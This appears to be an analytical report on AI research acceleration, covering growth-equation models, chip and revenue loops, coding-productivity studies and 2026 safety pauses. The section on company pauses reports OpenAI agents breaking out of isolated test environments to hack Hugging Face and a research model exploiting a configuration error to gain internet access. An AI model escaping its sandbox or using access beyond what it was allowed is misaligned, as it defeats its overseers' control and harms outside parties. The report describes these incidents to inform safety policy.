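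The share measures how much of the work Claude leads, regardless of that work's importance, so it is different from s, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. METR found that AI can't yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, which suggests that Claude mostly leads the less important parts. But Claude also assists with the work it doesn't lead, so its total contribution could be larger than the share implies.

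Tadepalli's formula for partly automated research gives a rough estimate of how much a company could gain by automating 26% of its research tasks. Even if AI did those tasks in unlimited quantity, the tasks people still did unaided would limit research output to 2.2 times its level without AI, at Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks can replace each other. The limit would be 1.35 times if tasks couldn't replace each other at all.

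Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the curve used. On a straight line through the two published figures, Claude leads half of the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. On an S-shaped curve through the same points, it already leads more than 90% in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the fact that the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

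Naam analysed OpenAI's records of its own research tasks and found no such rise. This suggests that the rise in Claude's share may not be typical of the industry, or that it depends on how Anthropic defines "leads". The finding is compatible with METR's result, since OpenAI measured work done without human help and Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from helping people. OpenAI still says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. METR assessed only Anthropic, so a comparable study of OpenAI would be very useful.

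### Whether the doubled pace will last

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it did not observe strongly diminishing returns. It therefore concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times as it learned more.

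If METR is right, a sudden stop within a year is unlikely. The rising difficulty of finding ideas, the slower limit in the growth equation, can still keep progress stable while researchers have plenty of chips and data.

A single improvement in tools probably can't explain the faster pace over the whole year. If the pace had doubled at once in October 2025 and research effort had otherwise kept doubling yearly, then under the growth equation with λ = 1, the pace would have fallen back to 1.3 times the old one by October 2026. METR's data fit a lasting change better. But Anthropic's staff received several better models during that year, and each could have sped up progress again before the effect of the previous one faded.

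We should expect rising uplift, more merged code and a larger share of work for Claude in a stable middle regime as well as in a runaway. For progress to continue at twice the old pace while ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing faster than it used to. AI can supply that growth by becoming more helpful with each model.

We can also estimate the strength of the feedback loop if we assume that the pace of progress has settled. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as assumed earlier, they now improve three times as fast as before, and would improve about 1.4 times as fast with only the non-AI causes. The loop would then multiply algorithmic progress by about 2.1, which implies a strength of about 0.53. This is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and well below the 1 that a runaway requires. But if the pace has not settled, the strength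 could still be above 1, because such a loop would produce the same measurements as it passed through a doubled pace.

The next table shows three hypothetical futures that start from a doubled pace. In the first, the doubling was a single jump that now fades as the growth equation predicts. In the second, the doubled pace is stable. In the third, the pace rises by half every year. All figures are multiples of the pace before the doubling.

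| | At the start | Average in the first year | Average in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading jump | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Stable middle regime | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Runaway | 2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

METR's confidence interval after a year of data was 1.5 to 2.8. All three averages for the first year fall inside it, so another year of benchmark scores, measured equally well, might not be enough to determine which future we were in. The second year's averages are far enough apart to distinguish the three. A faster runaway would be detectable sooner, while one that had only just crossed the threshold could take much longer to detect. More benchmarks would also help, particularly since Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many existing ones.

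Even the overall pace can stay the same while its causes change. Suppose it stayed at 1.9 times the old pace throughout the past year, but AI's share of the increase rose from 30% to METR's 80%. AI's contribution would have grown from 0.27 to 0.72 of the old pace, while the contribution from hiring or other causes shrank by the same amount. The 30% is hypothetical, but METR does think that AI's part has grown, so a steady pace over the next few months would be weak evidence that the feedback had stopped strengthening.

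To tell whether a rising pace of progress was a runaway, we would need to know how outside inputs had changed. If Anthropic moved a large part of its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, for example, progress would speed up until it had no more chips to move. The company could separate these causes by publishing, for each new model, the growth in algorithmic efficiency alongside the growth in research staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. If efficiency kept accelerating from one model to the next while these three inputs grew no faster than before, it would become hard to argue that progress was in a stable middle regime.

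## Economic evidence: chips, money and technology at large

The test for runaway AI progress at a company is whether progress would keep accelerating if the company's supply of chips and staff stopped growing. In practice, better AI earns money, which buys more chips. So even if better algorithms can't sustain acceleration alone, they might with money and chips from the rest of the economy.

### From revenue to chips

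In the economic loop, a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop both for a whole economy, where higher output pays for the chips, and for a single company, where higher sales do. They consider it self-evident that the company-level loop is already happening. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

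Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three parts, which must add up to more than 1. One is the core loop through better algorithms, for which their rough calibration gives 0.56. The others depend on u, the fraction by which a company's budget rises when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If we use their other estimates and give compute a weight of two-thirds in research, the condition becomes

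0.56 + 6.5u + 4.3u > 1

The term 6.5u comes from buying chips for training, and 4.3u comes from buying chips for research. The sum passes 1 when u is about 4%. If revenue triples in a year in which the best models gain 14 points, u is about 8%. With Naam's much weaker core loop of 0.1 to 0.2, u would have to be 7% to 8%, which is still plausible.

The economic loop is probably less powerful than this suggests. The 8% figure is probably too high because revenue also grows when customers find new uses for models they already have. The condition also assumes that a company with twice the money can buy twice the chips. One company can do that by outbidding its rivals, but if the whole industry tries, chip prices rise. If doubling the industry's spending buys only 1.4 times as many chips, the economic terms halve and u has to be about 8% even with a core loop of 0.56.

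### Research fields that help each other

AI can also improve the chips themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one research field makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback between fields and through higher output is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

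Consider a simplified example with two fields, software and chip design. AI labour is the number of chips times the quality of each chip times the efficiency of the software. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the software research, and a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort in chip design by only 0.1%. For chips I take r to be 5, the estimate for graphics chips mentioned earlier.

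| Field | Returns to research (r) | Weight of AI labour | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Chip design | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both together | | | 1.1 |

A 1% increase in AI labour eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient and chips 0.5% better. Together, these gains increase AI labour by 1.1%, which leads to a further 1.21% increase in the next round. The increases would shrink each round if only one field improved, but they grow when both do. If extra AI labour also raises economic output, and some of that output is spent on more chips, each round's increase is larger still.

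The example shows why automating a little chip research can have a large effect. In the full model of *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the economy's steady growth rate doubles if AI takes over 8% of tasks in every sector. An economy growing at 3% a year would then settle into an intermediate regime of about 6%. If AI takes over 13% of tasks, the stable path disappears and growth becomes explosive.

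### A singularity in six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Like Solomonoff's infinity, this one marks the point where the equations stop applying. The important question is whether growth would really accelerate for most of those six years.

That depends heavily on how well AI's work can make up for tasks that only people can do. The simulation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the ρ = 0 case from the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. If AI does 5% of the tasks, a thousand times as much AI labour raises output about 1.4-fold, and output can grow without limit as AI labour increases. If tasks are instead hard to substitute for each other, with ρ = −3, Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited AI labour on 5% of the tasks raises output by at most 7%,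 including the benefit of moving people to the remaining tasks.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their six-year calculation omits such bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also find that AI can overcome the bottlenecks if it keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. So the simulation's fixed 5% is too optimistic because it ignores bottlenecks, but also too pessimistic because more capable AI would probably take on more tasks.

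An economy just past the threshold could still take many decades to reach the point where the model goes to infinity. The chip-design part of the loop is also slow, since a new design takes many months to reach data centres. The six-year result assumes that software research is fully automated at the start, so it doesn't show how soon an economy with today's partial automation would take off.

### How long the supply of chips can keep growing

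The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. Economic growth caused by AI can't have paid for much of this expansion. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

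Most of the money for chips has therefore come from other uses, and that can't continue indefinitely. Suppose spending on AI chips is 1% of world output and doubles every year, while the world economy grows by 3% a year. Spending reaches 10% of output in about three and a half years and all of it in about seven. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'". Growth in the economic loop would then have to come from AI making the whole economy richer, and the evidence for that is still weak.

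Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, are more optimistic about how much investment AI could support. In their model of AI automation, growth surges more easily than they expected and justifies much larger investments. Investors who expect such growth could keep paying for chips long before it appears in the statistics, but they might stop if it came late.

Money also can't immediately buy everything a data centre needs. Even if each year's chips do 40% more work with the same electricity, the electricity supply to data centres has to more than double every year for computing power to grow 3.3-fold a year. AI processors also need fast memory chips, which only a few companies make. If the supply of memory grows by half each year and every processor needs the same amount, the number of usable processors can't grow faster than that for long, however much companies spend.

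Public opposition can also limit supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. These numbers don't show how much total construction slowed, because developers can sometimes build elsewhere.

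If growth in the supply of chips slows, AI progress could become slow again without anyone deciding to slow it. For example, if chips and staff doubled every three years instead of tripling every year, algorithmic efficiency would settle at about 1.7-fold growth a year, assuming a core loop of 0.56 and returns to research of 1. That is much slower than the threefold annual growth that human researchers achieved while their inputs were tripling, even though AI would be doing much of the research.

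A chip shortage can prevent a runaway only if the core loop is still below 1 when chip growth slows. If AI is already good enough at research to push the loop above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, a shortage would delay the runaway but not prevent it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether chip growth slows before or after AI learns to do most of the research.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

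Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The core loop needs only narrow capabilities. The economic loop needs capabilities that customers will pay for, which can include narrow ones such as coding, but it needs broad ones to make the whole economy much richer.

Algorithmic progress can even become runaway while progress in most other things AI does slows down. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 20%, but the same percentage gain in efficiency adds 30% less to broad capabilities than before. After each doubling, broad capabilities then grow at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times their previous rate.

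Cunningham and colleagues suggest that in such a case, AI might solve old problems in mathematics or computational chemistry while improving only slowly at messier work. But this gap might not last, because an AI system optimising benchmarks could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### More code, but few more releases

Software development offers a partial test of whether gains in a narrow skill turn into broader output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not yet adopted them. Autocomplete tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

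The number of projects rose by only 50%, however, and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. People may have limited time for apps, so total use is weaker evidence about whether AI made the apps better.

They attribute the pattern to bottlenecks in the work people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to the ρ of −3 used above. If the same elasticity applies between code and the other work needed for a release, and 2.8 times as much code produces 30% more releases, then even unlimited code would produce only about 33% more releases than before. Better coding tools would therefore add almost nothing until AI could also help with testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

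A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar bottleneck inside companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the study covered more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more requests to merge it, but they didn't complete significantly more of their planned tasks. Those tasks had not become larger or more complex, so changes in size or complexity don't explain the result.

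Review delays offset much of the gain. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting code to merging it rose from about 7 days to 10.5. With 23% more requests each waiting 49% longer, about 83% more would be waiting at any time. Companies assigned 14% more of their employees to review, far too few to keep up.

These studies are good evidence that making one step faster does little if the next step stays slow, but weaker evidence that AI's abilities will remain narrow. UA.News reports that AI agents wrote 23% of review comments by March 2026, and companies may need years to reorganise work around a new tool. An AI laboratory also may not have the same bottleneck, because a researcher can run an experiment with code that isn't safe enough to sell. Extra code may therefore help AI research more than it helps ordinary software companies.

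For broad progress to slow while narrow progress accelerated, the gain in releases from extra commits would have to shrink as tools improved. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that interactive agents increased releases by 20%. If this includes the effect of autocomplete, as the 140% increase in commits does, a 1% increase in commits came with about 0.21% more releases. With autonomous agents also included, the figure is about 0.25%. These results suggest that the gain was small but didn't shrink as the tools improved.

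### Technology outside AI

A similar bottleneck could limit how far AI speeds up research in medicine, energy or materials. Returns to research have also been much lower in the wider economy than in software, with an r of about 0.3 in the American data discussed earlier.

The table uses this r in the growth equation to show how much difference AI could make. It assumes that AI labour grows 3.3-fold a year with the supply of chips and that other research inputs grow by 5% a year, as they did in the American record. It leaves out improvements in AI software. It also uses ρ = 0, which puts no ceiling on what extra AI labour can achieve.

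| Weight of AI labour in research | Steady growth in productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% |

Even a weight of a tenth would eventually more than triple the growth rate. But with λ at 1, growth would take about nine years to get halfway from 1.5% to 5%, and by then the world would have more than 40,000 times as much AI computing power as at the start. Such rapid growth in chips seems unlikely to last that long. Faster AI research can therefore speed up technology in general, but a few years of rapid progress in algorithms might have only a modest effect on other fields, particularly those that depend on slow physical experiments.

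### An acceleration that stopped

The long acceleration of world population is the best historical example of such a loop starting and stopping. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer attributed the acceleration to larger populations having more ideas, which let the same land feed more people.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them. Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This order fits the theory, though four regions are a small sample and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

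This follows nearly the same equation as AI research. While most people lived close to subsistence, population was roughly the amount of land multiplied by the level of technology, just as AI labour is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Growth accelerated even though the amount of land was fixed.

The acceleration stopped because richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people to work on it, which broke the feedback loop. Economic growth settled at a faster but fairly steady rate. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts world economic growth at about 3% a year since 1900, so the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years.

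This shows that a runaway can end in an intermediate regime long before ideas run out. But the link that broke in human history has no close equivalent in AI, since a company that grows richer usually buys more chips. If the AI loop breaks, it will more likely be because chips, electricity or money become scarce, or because people decide to break it.

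## Case evidence: attempts to slow down on purpose

People could in principle hold AI progress at a middle rate even when the technology allows runaway progress. They would have to restrain it more whenever it sped up, as the rising difficulty of finding ideas does on its own in a stable regime. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their research for safety reasons, which gives a little evidence about whether this could work.

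### What the companies paused

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training continued. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August.

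In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

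Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

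These cases show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work within days and accept what OpenAI calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". They are much weaker evidence about whether a company can hold a slower pace for years. Each company decided for itself when to resume, and the pauses were too short to show up clearly in benchmark scores. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point and six weeks is about 1.6 points.

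Outsiders also can't easily check a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company kept releasing products. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

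OpenAI's new monitoring will last longer than its pauses. It adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If the same increase applied to all the AI systems doing research at a company whose compute doubled every year, the company would fall about three months behind. In a stable regime, its growth rate would then recover, as it does after any one-time change in research effort.

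Pauses after incidents might tighten as progress speeds up, if faster progress causes more incidents, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

### When chips accumulate during a pause

A long pause could also make later progress faster. Suppose a company stops improving its algorithms for a year but still doubles its number of chips during that time. When research resumes, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, and the next ideas are no harder to find than when it stopped.

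If AI does all the research, and if λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the growth equation becomes Ȧ = δ·C, so each year's gain in efficiency depends only on the chips available.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pause during the first year | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The company that paused triples its efficiency in the year after it restarts, instead of doubling it. It never overtakes the company that kept going, but it is only about five months behind after year 2 and ten weeks behind after year 3.

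This is more worrying when r is above 1. With λ at 1, getting from one level of efficiency to another takes the same total chip time with or without a pause. A runaway that would have taken two years from the start takes about 16 months after a one-year pause, because the company has more chips by then. The pause delays the end of the runaway by only about four months, and people have eight fewer months to respond while it is happening.

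The effect disappears if the chips don't accumulate, for example because the pause also covers purchases or the company permanently commits its new chips to customers. It is smaller if extra AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.3, doubling the chips makes the pace on restarting only 1.23 times its pre-pause level. The effect could also be small if research depends on near-frontier experiments and the company uses its new chips to make training runs larger, since it then can't run many more of those experiments.

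None of the 2026 pauses lasted long enough for this to matter much. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that adds 15% in six weeks. Anthropic's delay also differs in kind, because it postpones a training run while research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The new model will arrive later and may be better than it would have been, so the delay lengthens one cycle of the feedback loop without necessarily reducing the progress made in each cycle.

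### Why slowing alone is difficult

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, a company in a close race would continue development, even though the pressure to neglect safety is greatest then.

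On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", ETV Bharat reports. METR was at Anthropic at the time, and later concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That acceleration shows how much commercial and technical momentum a company would have to give up to follow Amodei's call. Most of it came before he made the call, so it doesn't show that the call had no effect. Even a six-week pause matters in such a race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

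In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A small table can show the usual argument for this, using invented numbers for how good each outcome is for one developer.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

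The developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes a voluntary slow pace unstable even if everyone wants one.

AI acceleration strengthens the temptation not to slow down. If progress became eight times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two years of progress at today's pace. If developers expect runaway progress, even a small lead could seem decisive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

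However, these payoffs may be wrong. If racing is dangerous enough to the company that does it, racing against a slow rival might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too. This is an assurance game, in which mutual racing and mutual slowing can both be stable, and the companies mainly need confidence that the other will slow down.

Some of what happened in September fits this better than a prisoner's dilemma. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But an endorsement requires little of them, and The Indian Express notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with the call.

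A company giving up part of its lead without a promise from its rivals would be better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic did this by holding back Mythos from February to June. But a company can still use a model for its own research while delaying its release, so a delay doesn't necessarily slow the feedback loop.

Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its example of responsible development, but he argues that by competing at the frontier it also encourages them to race. A company that slows down for six weeks may therefore still have sped up the industry overall.

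### Evaluators and enforceable rules

Outside evaluators could make cooperation more stable by catching a company that races in secret. Compared with continued cooperation, a developer in the table gains one point for each month it races while its rival slows, and loses one point for each month after the rival finds out and starts racing too. Over two years, the developer gains overall only if its racing stays secret for more than a year. Faster detection therefore helps, unless a runaway gives the developer a decisive lead within a few months.

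Amodei wants evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea. Evaluators would also need to report quickly to someone who can act, without the heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting from leading laboratories on how much research they have automated or how much compute they allocate to experiments directed by AI. Without these figures, a regulator couldn't tell when to tighten restrictions.

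Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next ones, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

If a training run takes 90 days and AI does the rest of the work instantly, about four generations of models could fit in a year. A 14-day wait per generation would reduce this to 3.5, a 60-day wait to 2.4, and a 90-day wait to 2. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

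Even if training runs became very short, a 60- to 90-day wait would limit AI to about four to six generations a year. But progress could keep accelerating, as with Ord's minimum generation time, because the wait doesn't limit the gain from each generation.

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. This would address the gap directly, if regulators could measure capabilities reliably. Amodei prefers blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, though he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Such thresholds could make the pace of capabilities progress depend on progress in safety.

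Somebody independent would have to decide when a developer has crossed a threshold, because a developer that decides for itself has a strong reason to wait for clearer evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that concrete thresholds could also make compromise easier, because someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate loses little by agreeing to a limit that applies only if it does. They propose moving people and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work and to spreading existing AI more widely, which would make slowing down less expensive and keep the chips in use. They warn that without preparation, politicians might respond to a crisis with crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

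Some proposals would cap AI's capabilities instead of controlling the speed of progress. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, UA.News reports. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

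### Limits on compute and the race with China

Competition between countries is harder to control because no regulator has authority over all of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that America could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, because Chinese developers would then have less to learn from American models and methods. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't learn from American work.

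Limiting American compute might also set the United States back less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that halving training compute would lower a model's score by about 4.5 ECI points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate. That is a large part of a six-month lead, but not all of it. Having less compute for experiments would add to the loss over time.

ChinaTalk's argument holds only if Chinese progress continues to rely on American progress. If Chinese developers had AI systems good enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, slowing American research would no longer slow them much. A one-sided slowdown is therefore safest before anyone has such systems, but that is also when there is the least evidence that a slowdown is needed.

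An international agreement would avoid this problem if each side could check that the other was complying. Chan and colleagues propose developing verification tools, increasing oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, and preparing ways to pause particular workloads there. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking. They also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours, which would give the others a good reason to resist the rules.
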